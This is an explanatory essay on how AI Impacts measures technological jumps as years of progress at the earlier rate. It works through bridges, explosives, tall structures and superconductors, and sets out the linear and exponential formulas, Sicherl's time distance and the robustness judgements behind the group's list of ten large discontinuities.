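# Measuring a technological jump in years of progress at the earlier rate

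## Why jumps in technology are measured in years

Technologies usually improve in small steps, but occasionally one improves a great deal at once. One way to measure such a jump is to count the years that the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence (AI) may develop, used this as its standard measure in a study of technological history from the pyramids to superconductors. The group wanted to know whether AI might improve in a sudden leap, so it looked for times when other technologies had.

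The George Washington Bridge in New York is a convenient example. Rick Korzekwa's *Description vs simulated prediction* (2020) traces the longest suspension-bridge span (the distance between two neighbouring supports) from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average gain of 3.8 metres a year. The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with a span of about 1,067 metres, roughly 500 metres longer than the previous record. The new record was about 1.9 times the old one, or "virtually double the span of its largest predecessor", as the American Society of Civil Engineers puts it on its page *George Washington Bridge*. At 3.8 metres a year, builders would have needed more than 130 years to add those 500 metres. AI Impacts' case study *Historic trends in bridge span length* (2020) puts the jump at 132 years.

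Any of these figures would do for someone who cares only about bridges, but comparing the bridge with another technology is harder. Engineers rate an explosive by its relative effectiveness, which is the weight of TNT that does the same work as one unit of weight of the explosive. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale over roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons rated around 4,500 in 1945. Metres can't be converted into TNT equivalents, so the raw units don't show whether this was a bigger jump than the bridge.

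Multiples are easier to compare across fields because they are pure numbers. The bridge record nearly doubled, while the explosives record grew more than two thousandfold. But a doubling can equal a few months of progress in one field and a generation of progress in another. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) cites measured improvement rates for 28 technologies, ranging from 3% to 65% a year. Performance takes about 23 years to double at the slowest rate and little more than one year at the fastest. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patent citations to estimate rates for 1,757 areas of technology, which range from 1.9% to 228.8% a year. These are estimates from patents and not measurements of performance, so the extremes deserve some caution. The average area improves by about 19% a year, which doubles performance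 in under four years, but more than 60% of the areas improve by less than 12.5% a year.

Some scales have an arbitrary zero, so multiples on them are meaningless. Chess programs, for example, have Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, and a program rated 3,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,500. A jump on such a scale can still be measured in years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes a jump in computer chess in 2007 as a bit over five years of progress at previous rates.

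Measuring jumps in years avoids both problems because it compares each jump with the earlier rate of progress in its own field. Dividing metres by metres per year gives years, as does dividing rating points by rating points per year. On this measure, which at least puts both jumps in the same unit, the bridge was a jump of 132 years and the first nuclear weapons were a jump of around 7,000 years, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014).

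Figures in years may not all measure the same thing, because the amount of progress that counts as a year depends on which earlier rate the researcher picks. AI Impacts calculates that the longest bridge span of any type grew by about 0.25 feet a year before 1826 and by about 35 feet a year afterwards. An extra 100 feet is 400 years of progress at the first rate and less than three at the second.

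### Reading the graph

A graph of record bridge spans has opening dates along the bottom and span lengths up the side. Span length is the *metric*, the quantity whose progress is being tracked. Only a bridge with a longer span than every earlier bridge gets a dot, placed at its opening date and length. The dots make up the *record series*, which can only rise.

The choice of metric matters because a new machine could greatly improve one measure and barely change another. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists several possible metrics for the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, including the cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton and the number of injured workers. For bridges, AI Impacts preferred span length to total length, partly because it is not always clear where a road ends and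 a bridge begins. The group also reasoned that extra money can more easily add spans than lengthen them, so a longer span is better evidence of better technology.

The size of a technological jump depends on the metric. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, and "nuclear weapons were a 7,000-year jump" is shorthand for a jump in that metric. Per dollar, they may not have been an improvement at all. AI Impacts puts TNT at roughly $10,000 a ton in 2014 dollars, and the same explosive energy from an early nuclear bomb at nearly $17,000, even without the cost of developing the bomb. The comparison is rough, since the first price covers only the explosive material and the second covers more of the weapon.

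A straight line drawn along the dots up to 1929 is the *prior trend*, and the date of the first dot it uses is its *start date*. Extending the line past the last of these dots, on the assumption that things continue as before, is *extrapolation*. A straight line on ordinary graph paper shows *linear* growth, in which the metric gains the same amount each year, like the 3.8 metres of the bridges. In *exponential* growth, the metric gains the same percentage each year, like savings at compound interest, so the yearly gains get bigger and the line bends upward. Exponential growth forms a straight line on paper where each equal step up the side represents a doubling.

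Many technologies follow the exponential pattern over the long run. The best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Singh and colleagues cite studies going back to 1965 as evidence for the pattern, though real records fluctuate around the curve. AI Impacts expects a trend to be either linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else.

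With an exponential trend it is easiest to count doublings. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, does this for explosives. A weight of explosive that could blow up one tree stump in the year 800 could blow up more than three in the 1930s, which is fewer than two doublings in 1,100 years. A decade later the figure was about nine thousand stumps, more than eleven further doublings. At the old pace, eleven doublings take about 6,000 years, and Grace accordingly wrote of "6000 years of progress in one step". (The later figure of 7,000 comes from a revised calculation.)

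The dot for 1931 sits far above the line, and the gap can be measured in metres or in years. The vertical distance from the dot to the line, called the *residual*, is in metres. The line gives about 572 metres for 1931, so the bridge was about 495 metres longer than the trend implied. Earlier dots have residuals too, usually small ones, because no real series follows its line exactly. The horizontal distance is in years. The line does not reach 1,067 metres until the early 2060s, about 130 years after the bridge opened.

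Statisticians have used the sideways reading elsewhere. Sicherl (2011), in *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures*, calls it *time distance*, the gap in time between two series that reach the same level. It can give a very different impression from a percentage. In *S-TIME-DISTANCE* (2018), the gap in life expectancy between women and men in the European Union is less than 7%, but the time distance is 26 years, meaning that men lived as long as women had 26 years earlier. The same work recommends time units as "comparable across variables, fields of concern and units of comparison", a property needed to compare bridges with explosives.

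The bridge figure is less reliable, though, because only one end of the gap was observed. The 26 years separate recorded life expectancies of women and of men. For the bridge, only the dot is on record. The other end is a date in the 2060s on an extrapolated line, and nobody can check what bridge builders would have done by then without the George Washington Bridge.

The method also needs some earlier progress to extrapolate from. AI Impacts gives the example of the Xootr, a brand of scooter. The number of Xootrs in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production. Because the earlier rate of progress was zero, that first scooter represents infinitely many years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts sets these initial jumps aside because every metric that starts at zero has one.

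### A jump and a change of pace

After a sudden improvement, progress may continue at its earlier pace or at a new one. On the graph, a pure jump is a step, where the dots move up at once and then continue at the old slope. A change in the rate of progress is a bend, after which the dots follow a steeper line.

If bridge spans have been growing by 3.8 metres a year, a bridge that adds 380 metres at once makes a century of progress. If the old pace then resumes, every later record comes a century early, and the lead over the old trend stays at a century. If instead no bridge stands out but spans start to grow by 38 metres a year, each year brings ten years of progress at the old rate, so the lead grows by nine years annually. After eleven years the lead is 99 years, and spans are about as long as they would be eleven years after the single jump, but the lead is still growing.

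The land speed record is close to a pure bend, a change in the rate of progress without a jump. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the record was rising by about 1.8 miles per hour a year shortly before the first jet-propelled cars, and then by 164 miles per hour a year. Measured against one straight line through all the records, no single car was as much as ten years ahead, because the new records came so close together that each added only a modest amount to the last. Splitting the history into several lines does produce jumps of more than ten years. A measure that takes the records one at a time can therefore miss a very large change if it is spread over enough records.

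A technology can jump and also start improving faster. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and physicists have long looked for ones that work at higher temperatures. In 1987 a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen raised the record to over 90 kelvin, a jump that AI Impacts measures as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. That figure doesn't include the faster progress that followed, which went from 0.41 kelvin a year to 5.7, about fourteen times as fast. Grace suspects that in cases like this the faster pace is the more basic event, and that the jump is just the start of it.

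### Where the measure comes from

Rating machines by date is an older idea than AI Impacts. In *Relating Technology to Acquisition Costs*, Nelson and Timson (1974) of the RAND Corporation rated military jet engines by the "time of arrival" of their level of performance. *An Approach to the Life-Cycle Analysis of Aircraft Turbine Engines* (Nelson, 1979) describes a model, built on 26 earlier engines, that predicts the calendar quarter in which an engine with a given performance should arrive. Subtracting the quarter in which the engine passed its qualification test from the predicted quarter shows how far ahead of its time it was. The purpose was to estimate costs, and Nelson and Timson found that their estimates improved when they added the time of arrival to the conventional variables.

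AI Impacts developed its own version of the measure while asking whether AI would progress abruptly. Some observers expected a massive jump in AI capability, for instance because a single insight might transform software and because new programs can spread without new factories. Grace argued in January 2015 that researchers should try to settle the question early, since the answer affects how useful other evidence is. Tracking AI's performance or the rate at which it replaces workers is informative if AI improves gradually, but gives much less warning if it improves abruptly. Researchers could form a starting expectation from the history of other technologies, then revise it using evidence about AI itself.

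The group published its main page on the investigation in February 2015. That August, AI Impacts (2015) offered rewards of about $50 to $500 for good examples of sudden progress, and described the measure as the "number of years worth of progress at past rates". Jeremy Hsu reported the offer in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* for *Discover* magazine. Through the rewards and other appeals, the group collected around ninety suggestions, many of which it never used because it lacked data.

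Several people worked on the cases over the following years, using somewhat different methods. In 2019 the group tried to make their methods consistent, and AI Impacts (2019) set out the common procedure. Grace's summary of the whole investigation followed in April 2020. By then the group was using the definition that the rest of the field has since adopted. A discontinuity is "abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation", and its size is how many years early the progress came.

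"Expected" in that definition refers to the trend line, not to what anyone believed at the time. Korzekwa distinguishes between studying how past jumps happened and studying how well a forecaster of the day would have predicted them. AI Impacts concentrated on the first. Nobody can say with much confidence what a weapons expert would have forecast just before the first nuclear test, especially since governments kept the relevant work secret. Describing what happened doesn't require guessing at such forecasts, and Korzekwa adds that it makes different technologies easier to compare.

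## The calculation, step by step

AI Impacts explains its calculation with an imaginary technology. The last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been two units a year. A new development has just reached 800 units. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity size is 95 years.

That arithmetic is easy. It is harder to decide beforehand whether the new record is fit to measure at all and how to derive the earlier rate of two units a year.

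### Which records qualify

AI Impacts measures a record only if at least two others came before it, because a single earlier record shows how good the technology was but not how fast it was improving. Two earlier records are enough to calculate a rate, but two points don't make a well-established trend, so at the end of the procedure a researcher also judges whether each jump clearly departs from one.

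The group also leaves out a record if it expects earlier ones to be missing from its data. Suppose somebody had reached 700 units two years before the 800, and no account of it survives. At two units a year, the apparent jump of 95 years was really a jump of 47 years followed by one of 48. This may have happened with early cotton gins. AI Impacts found apparent jumps of over a thousand years each in 1747 and 1788, in the weight of cotton one person could gin in a day, and warned that these could easily reflect its own ignorance of early machines.

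The group also excludes any record whose value is too ambiguous. Records that the group doesn't measure can still help establish the trend for later ones.

A researcher who lacks a long series for one record can sometimes use a related series instead. AI Impacts has no long series for the world's largest ship, but it does have one for the largest ships of Britain's Royal Navy, and it concludes from this that the *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian steamship of 1858, was very likely a discontinuity. If ship sizes were growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead at the navy's rate. A faster rate would give fewer years, but the world record can't have been rising much faster than the navy's. It began at or above the navy's, since the world's largest ship can never be smaller than the navy's largest, and AI Impacts reports that it was only about 4% above the navy's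 three years before the *Great Eastern*. The world record's own rate is therefore unlikely to give a figure much lower than 400 years.

Old sources are often vague about sizes and dates. When a source gives a range, AI Impacts enters the best figure it is confident somebody had reached, so it records a value between 10 and 12 as 10. If it knows only that progress came between 2010 and 2015, it uses 2015. This caution makes a jump look smaller if the vague record is the jump itself, but bigger if the vague record is the one just before, because the jump then starts from a lower value and a later date. The group may note the higher value when it is likely and would affect the next record.

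### The earlier rate

For each record that qualifies, a researcher decides what the trend looked like just beforehand by choosing a straight line or an exponential curve, and a start date. The start date can be later than the first record if progress seems to have moved to a faster pace. AI Impacts leaves both choices to the researcher's judgement. It reconsiders them at every record, but in most series it changes them only occasionally.

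The rate is then the average yearly increase from the first record in the chosen period to the last. For example, suspension-bridge spans gained an average of 3.8 metres a year between 1826 and 1929.

A statistician would more often use a line of best fit, which passes as close as possible to all the points. AI Impacts' method uses only the first and last records, so those in between have no effect on the rate. Suppose the imaginary technology stood at 400 units a century before it reached 600, which gives the example's rate of two units a year. Adding a record of 420 units 25 years before the 600 leaves that rate unchanged, but the line of best fit through all three records rises by only 1.6 units a year. At that rate, the jump to 800 amounts to 120 years of progress instead of 95.

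AI Impacts defends the shortcut by arguing that the researcher has already picked a period with a reasonably consistent trend, so the average is a fair proxy for the progress to expect each year. That seems right, but the result then depends heavily on the researcher choosing the period carefully. In the example with 420 units, progress sped up from about 0.3 units a year to more than seven, and a careful researcher might not have accepted the whole century as one trend.

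One convenience of the shortcut is that the trend always passes exactly through the last record. A line of best fit usually misses it, so the analyst has to decide whether to measure the new jump from the line or from the record. In the example, the fitted line is at 540 units in the year when the record was 600, and measuring from the line would make the jump equal to nearly 158 years of progress.

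An error in the last record, however, changes both the size of the jump and the rate. If the true figure was 620 units instead of 600, the rate rises to 2.2 units a year and the jump shrinks to 180 units, or 77 years. If it was 580, the result is 117 years. An error of about 3% in that record can therefore move the result by about 20 years in either direction. For this reason, AI Impacts pays more attention to the period just before an apparent jump than to gaps between older records with little progress.

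### Progress that is merely late

With a linear trend, the whole calculation is:

discontinuity size = (new record − last record) ÷ annual gain − years since the last record

The George Washington Bridge's gain over the previous record equals about 133.5 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the two years since that record leaves a jump of about 132 years.

Subtracting the wait between records hardly matters for the bridge, but it can matter a lot when records are far apart. If the imaginary technology had stayed at 600 units for a century and then reached 800, the calculation would give 100 years of progress minus 100 years of waiting, or zero. AI Impacts intends this result. The old trend, extended from the last record, would have reached 800 that same year, so the new record was not early. If the wait had been 150 years, the result would be minus 50, meaning that the new record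 came 50 years later than the trend predicted, even though it arrived all at once.

The Washington Monument of 1884 shows the effect in real data. It was only about nine metres taller than the previous record for any structure, 160 metres, set in 1311. The record had risen by an average of about 1.4 centimetres a year over the whole history of building up to then, so nine metres was nearly 680 years of progress. Subtracting the 573 years that had passed since 1311 leaves a discontinuity of about 106 years. AI Impacts lists the monument among its jumps of more than a century.

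A forecaster in 1311 using only the long-run average would have expected the new record in about 1990. The measure compares that date with the date the record was actually set. Someone might still reasonably call the monument sudden, whatever the trend implied, if no taller structure had appeared in their lifetime or their great-grandparents', but the measure isn't designed to capture that kind of suddenness.

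### Exponential trends and doubling times

If progress is exponential, the same percentage gain takes the same time at any level. A researcher therefore works with logarithms, which turn equal percentage gains into equal steps:

discontinuity size = ln(new record ÷ last record) ÷ annual log growth − years since the last record

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and annual log growth is the average yearly increase in the logarithm of the metric. When growth is slow, it nearly equals the annual percentage growth.

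The exponential calculation also requires the imaginary technology's starting value, because a rate of two units a year doesn't determine a percentage growth rate. The rise from 400 to 600 units is a factor of 1.5, which has a natural logarithm of about 0.405. Over a century, that is annual log growth of about 0.00405. The jump from 600 to 800 is a factor of 1.33, with a logarithm of about 0.288. Dividing 0.288 by 0.00405 gives about 71 years of progress, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves 66. The same records give 95 years on a straight line and 66 on an exponential curve.

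It is often easier to think in doublings. If the metric doubles every T years and the new record is R times the last one, then:

discontinuity size = T × log₂(R) − years since the last record

The term log₂(R) is the number of doublings in the jump, which is 1 for a twofold improvement and 2 for a fourfold one. The revised figure of roughly 7,000 years for nuclear weapons is based on this count. Relative effectiveness rose from 0.5 in the year 800 to 1.85 in 1942, or one doubling every 605 years. The first nuclear weapons added about 11.2 more doublings, which would take about 6,800 years at that rate. The three years between 1942 and 1945 make almost no difference.

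The formula can also be reversed to find how large an improvement must be to count as a given number of years of progress. A record that comes one year after the last and is ten years ahead of the trend represents eleven years of progress. It would have to be 38% better than the old record in a technology that improves by 3% a year, and almost 250 times the old record in one that improves by 65% a year.

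### Why the exponential figure is smaller

For any rising metric, the exponential reading gives fewer years than the linear one if both use the same first, last and new records. In the example, the results are 66 and 95 years.

On the graph, a straight line and an exponential curve both pass through 400 and 600 units. The curve is below the line between those points, so it must be rising faster when they meet again at 600. There it rises about 2.4 units a year, compared with two for the line. Its rate keeps increasing, to 3.2 units a year at 800, so it reaches 800 before the line does.

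Let a, b and c be the first, last and new records. Both readings multiply the length of the trend in years by a ratio, which is (c − b) ÷ (b − a) for the line and ln(c ÷ b) ÷ ln(b ÷ a) for the curve. The slope of ln x is 1 ÷ x, which is less than 1 ÷ b above b and more than 1 ÷ b below it. This makes ln(c ÷ b) less than (c − b) ÷ b, and ln(b ÷ a) more than (b − a) ÷ b. The line's ratio is (c − b) ÷ b divided by (b − a) ÷ b, so the curve's ratio has a smaller numerator and a larger denominator. The curve therefore gives fewer years than the line, and this remains true after the same number of elapsed years is subtracted from both.

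The two readings differ more when the jump is bigger. If the new record had been 6,000 units instead of 800, the straight line would give 2,695 years and the curve about 563.

### Slow trends produce large numbers

Since the calculation divides by the earlier rate, a slow rate makes any jump look large. An extra 200 units equals 100 years of progress at two units a year, 1,000 years at 0.2 units a year, and 10,000 years at 0.02. With either formula, the result grows without limit as the earlier rate approaches zero, and at zero it is infinite, as it was for the first Xootr scooter.

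The Eiffel Tower is close to that extreme. At 300 metres, it was about 1.8 times as tall as the Washington Monument, which had held the record for five years. The George Washington Bridge beat its predecessor by a slightly larger factor but counts as 132 years of progress, while AI Impacts puts the tower at around 10,000 years in its series of the tallest structures ever built. Most of the difference arises because the height record had risen by only about 1.4 centimetres a year in the centuries before the tower.

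The result is also more sensitive to errors in the earlier rate when that rate is slow. An error of one centimetre a year would change the bridge's figure by less than six months, but adding one centimetre a year to the tower's rate would reduce its figure by about 4,000 years.

### Units and curves

Changing from metres to feet makes no difference to the result. It multiplies the jump and the annual gain by the same number, which cancels when you divide the jump by the annual gain. In the exponential formula, the number cancels earlier, inside each ratio.

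Moving the scale's zero also doesn't change the result if the trend is linear. Superconducting temperatures give the same number of years in kelvin and in degrees Celsius, because the two scales have steps of the same size. But the exponential formula requires a meaningful zero. In Celsius, the early superconducting records are all negative, so they don't have ordinary logarithms.

Some changes look like a change of units but alter the shape of the trend. Suppose the imaginary technology is an aircraft that flies a route of 2,400 kilometres, and the units are kilometres per hour. The records of 400, 600 and 800 are then flights of six, four and three hours. On a linear trend in speed, the last improvement is 95 years ahead. On a linear trend in hours, the record fell by two hours in a century, so one more hour is 50 years of progress, and the discontinuity is 45 years. The results differ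 because a straight line in speed is a different forecast from a straight line in hours.

The exponential reading is 66 years whether the metric is time or speed, because halving the time and doubling the speed are the same size step on a logarithmic scale. This is larger than the linear reading in hours, so the rule that exponential readings are smaller reverses for a metric that falls.

There is no general reason to prefer speed to hours, or the reverse, so it is sensible to try several forms of a metric. AI Impacts did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, using the share of images that the program labelled wrongly, the logarithm of that share and its inverse. None showed a jump of more than ten years relative to the previous two years of competition results. Their agreement makes the answer more convincing than any one form would have, though two years is a short trend.

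### Time distance

The calculation is a special case of time distance, the time between two series reaching the same level. Sicherl's 2011 paper for the OECD presents time distance as a complement to the usual comparisons. Sicherl's *A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (1987) gives an example from wages. In 1976 men's average real wage was 37% higher than women's, and men had already reached women's 1976 wage in 1969.

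Both dates in the wage example are in the past, so Sicherl calls the distance between them ex post. The ex ante distance is the time women's wages will take to reach men's current level, and it depends on a growth rate that nobody has observed yet. With steady exponential growth, it is the logarithm of the ratio of men's current wage to women's, divided by the future growth rate of women's wages. A gap of 37% would take about ten and a half years to cover at 3% a year and about half as long at 6%.

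This is the earlier exponential formula without the subtraction. The subtraction appears when one series is a technology's records and the other is the continuation of its own prior trend. In AI Impacts' example, the trend would reach 800 units 100 years after the last record, but the technology reaches that level after five, so the time distance is 95 years. The size of a discontinuity is this time distance, measured at the level of the new record.

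AI Impacts doesn't cite Sicherl's work in its description of the method, and the two may well have developed similar calculations independently. Sicherl leaves the future growth rate open, since governments may be able to change it, and treats the ex ante distance as something policy can shorten. AI Impacts instead uses the past average rate, because it aims to compare the jump with the past.

A closer parallel compares one series with its own history. *Comparing Transition Depression with the Earlier Depressions in Developed Countries* (Sicherl, 2011) measures economic collapses by how many years earlier a country had first reached the output to which it fell. In 1933, US output was 30% below its 1929 level and back to its 1918 level, a distance of 15 years. Hungary's output fell less after 1989, by 21%, but the fall took the country back 21 years, to about 1972. Hungary went back further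 because it had been growing more slowly, at about 1.5% a year between 1972 and 1989, against more than 3% for the United States between 1918 and 1929. Dividing by a slow growth rate inflates the Eiffel Tower's figure in the same way. Unlike a technological jump, though, a collapse returns an economy to a level it has already reached, so both dates are on record and nobody has to extrapolate.

Time distance can also be used to judge forecasts. Sicherl's *A Novel Methodology for Comparisons in Time and Space* (1997) listed forecasting among the measure's possible uses. Granger and Jeon's *A time-distance criterion for evaluating forecasting models* (2003) made it a criterion for comparing forecasting models, and their *Comparing forecasts of inflation using time distance* (2003) applied it to inflation. Forecasts are usually scored by how far they were from the actual value on a given date.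 If a forecaster expected inflation of 3% in June and it was 4%, the error is one percentage point. But if the forecaster expected inflation to reach 4% in September and it did so in June, the forecast was also three months late. A forecast that gets the shape of a rise right but the timing wrong can be far off on every date, so measuring its error in months may describe the fault better than percentage points.

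An extrapolated trend is a simple forecast, and the size of a discontinuity is the number of years by which that forecast was late. For example, if a level of 800 units arrived 95 years before the trend predicted, the discontinuity is 95 years.

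## What the historical cases show about thresholds

AI Impacts calls a record a *substantial* discontinuity if it is at least ten years ahead of the prior trend. A substantial discontinuity is *large* if it is at least 100 years ahead and *moderate* otherwise. The group gives no reason for choosing these thresholds, which are presumably convenient round numbers.

AI Impacts applied these labels to 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 substantial discontinuities. A researcher then judged whether each one was *robust*, meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend, and most were not.

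| | All | Judged robust |
|---|---|---|
| Large (at least 100 years) | 39 | 14 |
| Moderate (10 to 100 years) | 49 | 6 |
| Total | 88 | 20 |

The 14 discontinuities that were both large and robust came from only ten events, because one event can break several records. The Pyramid of Djoser, built in Egypt around 2650 BC, counts three times because AI Impacts kept three versions of the record for the tallest structure, which are identical that far back. The *Great Eastern* counts twice, for its cargo capacity and its weight. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic also counts twice, for moving passengers and for moving weapons. Grace considers the number of events more interesting than the number of discontinuities, since anyone can invent more metrics that closely resemble an existing one.

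| Event | Metric | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 2,085 |
| Second working telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German artillery piece, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
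| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Yttrium-based superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

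Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contain at least one large robust discontinuity. AI Impacts started from suggestions of technologies that might have jumped and preferred metrics that looked likely to show a jump, so it treats its percentages as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are among technologies in general. Even this upper bound is uncertain, because the group studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest.

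### Two metres that count as 138 years

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* gives the clearest evidence that the number of years alone doesn't identify the striking cases. Its series starts with a five-metre structure in about 10,000 BC, and over the next 11,500 years the record rose by an average of little more than a centimetre a year.

AI Impacts tracked both the tallest structure ever built and the tallest one standing at the time. The two records differ because church spires sometimes fell and nobody replaced them. In 1569 Beauvais Cathedral in France reached 153 metres and became the tallest freestanding structure then standing, two metres above the record set in 1549. At the earlier rate of 1.26 centimetres a year, two metres is 158 years of progress. Subtracting the 20 years that had passed leaves 138, so Beauvais counts as a large discontinuity in that record. It was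 not the tallest structure ever built, because Lincoln Cathedral had been seven metres taller in 1311.

The same arithmetic applies to the other structures of the period:

| Structure | Record | Extra height | Earlier rate per year | Years of progress | Years since last record | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauvais Cathedral, 1569 | Standing | 2 m | 1.26 cm | 158 | 20 | 138 |
| Rouen Cathedral, 1876 | Standing | 3.7 m | 1.20 cm | 309 | 2 | 307 |
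| Washington Monument, 1884 | Ever built | 9.3 m | 1.37 cm | 679 | 573 | 106 |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | Ever built | 130.7 m | 1.38 cm | 9,454 | 5 | 9,449 |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | Standing | 130.7 m | 2.2 m | 59 | 5 | 54 |

At these slow rates, a structure needs less than 1.5 metres of extra height to make a jump of 100 years. Rouen Cathedral was only 2.5% taller than its predecessor and no taller than the record holder of 1549, but its jump, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, is nearly three times as large as the Washington Monument's.

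The Eiffel Tower appears in two series, with a lead of 9,449 years in one and 54 in the other. In both, it beat the Washington Monument by 131 metres after five years. The smaller figure is for standing structures, where AI Impacts began a new trend in 1874, when builders had started to break the record every few years. On that trend, heights rose by 2.2 metres a year, about 160 times the long-run rate.

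The Empire State Building shows the opposite effect. In 1931 it added 62 metres to the record for the tallest building, about thirty times what Beauvais had added to its own record, but skyscraper heights were already rising by almost six metres a year. The jump equals about 9.6 years of progress at the earlier rate, which the catalogue rounds up to ten and includes as a moderate discontinuity.

### The robust judgement

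AI Impacts added the "robust" label for cases like Beauvais. It explains that many records are ahead of the best-guess trend without being surprising, because the data leave much doubt about what the trend was. If a few scattered points would fit several different lines, a new point is bound to miss most of them. Grace adds that the less certain the trend is, the bigger a jump has to be to fall clearly outside it.

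Grace published the judgements in a spreadsheet, with a brief explanation beside most of the rejections. Some trends were too short. The series for speed across the Atlantic has only two entries before Columbus's second voyage in 1493, one from around the year 999 and one from his first voyage. The second voyage averaged 5.8 knots, against 3.3 for the first, which equals 1,465 years of progress at the earlier rate. This jump is counted three times, because a ship could carry passengers, messages or weapons. The researcher rejected all three because of the short trend, and noted that nobody had been trying to set a speed record.

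Other trends had too few records for the time they covered. The argon flash, an extremely bright light source, was about 1,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in 1943, but that trend rests on only a handful of records spread over more than two thousand years. The Chakzam Bridge of 1430 was 2,230 years ahead, a far larger jump than the George Washington Bridge's, but the data are so old and sparse that there may well have been longer bridges that nobody now knows about.

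A jump could also be too small compared with the ordinary variation in its series. The steamship *Oregon* crossed the Atlantic in 1884 about 1.4 knots faster than the previous record, which is ten years of progress but may be only noise.

The researcher rejected the cathedrals and the Washington Monument because their trends had stalled. Progress had stopped before the monument, and the standing record had fallen before Beauvais. The researcher rejected the Eiffel Tower for a similar reason in the series where it scores 9,449 years, but accepted it in the series where it scores 54. In that series, builders had been making steady progress and the tower clearly departed from the trend, although the researcher considered a trend of four points a little questionable.

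A big jump can also leave later records without a clear trend to be measured against. The Paris Gun sent shells to an altitude of about 42 kilometres in 1918, and the German V-2 rocket doubled that in 1942. The V-2's jump was nominally 120 years, but it didn't qualify because normal progress was no longer clear after the Paris Gun. Grace excluded the second of the great Egyptian pyramids, at Meidum, on the same grounds, even though its jump was nominally over 1,000 years.

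Together, these judgements removed 68 of the 88 discontinuities, including 25 of the 39 large ones. Size in years was a poor predictor of which ones remained. The Fairey Delta 2, a British aircraft that broke the airspeed record in 1956, remained with a discontinuity of 19 years.

The Pyramid of Djoser is a harder case. The spreadsheet records that its jump clearly diverges from the trend, but also that it does not look impressive compared with a trend in progress, because the data are old and sparse. Grace still counts the pyramid as robust.

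This seems reasonable given how big the jump was. The Pyramid of Djoser was 62.5 metres tall, and the previous record was 13 metres, for the Anu Ziggurat in Mesopotamia. Grace suspects that 13 metres may be wrong, because the ziggurat supported a temple that looks about as tall as the ziggurat itself. If the true height was 26 metres, the exponential calculation gives about 1,800 years of progress instead of 8,500, but the pyramid is still far outside any plausible trend.

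The label "robust" depends on a single researcher's judgement of each case, so there is no second set of judgements to show how often two people would agree. The project has also used the word in more than one sense. AI Impacts' summary of the bridge data calls five of its eight discontinuities robust because they survive slight changes to the extrapolation, but Grace found only one bridge, the George Washington Bridge, that was clearly out of line with the history.

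Grace would not be surprised if closer work changed one or two entries on the list of ten events, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three. This is a personal estimate of reliability, but it is useful because Grace had already found and corrected many mistakes in the data.

### Moving the lines

When Grace's summary appeared online, readers raised several objections to the thresholds. One asked why significance should depend on a binary cut-off. The Washington Monument's jump of 106 years counts as large, while the 90-year jump of the Burj Khalifa, the Dubai skyscraper finished in 2009, counts as moderate, though only the Burj Khalifa's was judged robust.

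The catalogue gives a size for every discontinuity, so we can check how different thresholds would change the results. Raising the lower threshold from ten years to 20 would remove 23 of the 88 discontinuities, but only one of the 20 robust ones, the Fairey Delta 2. The upper threshold matters more for the list of ten events. Raising it to 150 years would remove the George Washington Bridge and the superconductor, leaving eight. Lowering it to 75 years would add the Burj Khalifa and the British warship *Warrior* of 1860, for a total of twelve.

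The cut-offs are arbitrary, but the robust results don't depend much on them. A reader who dislikes the labels can ignore them and use the sizes of the jumps.

The same reader raised a more serious problem by asking why one timescale should apply to every activity. The history of book production illustrates this problem. AI Impacts used a series that gives the number of books produced over the previous hundred years, with one entry every century or half-century. An entry in such a series can easily be a hundred years ahead of the trend, because a hundred years is only one or two data points. Five of the entries are substantial discontinuities, and four of those are large, including the one that follows the printing press. Grace didn't consider the press's jump remarkable, because neighbouring centuries had jumps of similar size. A gap of a hundred years would mean something very different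 in a series with new records every few months.

### Fast fields and slow fields

The most important objection came from another reader, who argued that the thresholds effectively exclude most recent technologies. A discontinuity is supposed to be a departure from a field's own pace, but the thresholds are fixed numbers of calendar years. Where technology already improves quickly, getting 100 years ahead takes a gigantic improvement.

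The exponential formula shows how large the effect is. For a record that comes immediately after the last one, the improvement needed to reach each line is:

| Earlier rate of progress | Needed for 10 years | Needed for 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1.1 times | 2.7 times |
| 3% a year | 1.3 times | 19 times |
| 19% a year | 5.7 times | 36 million times |
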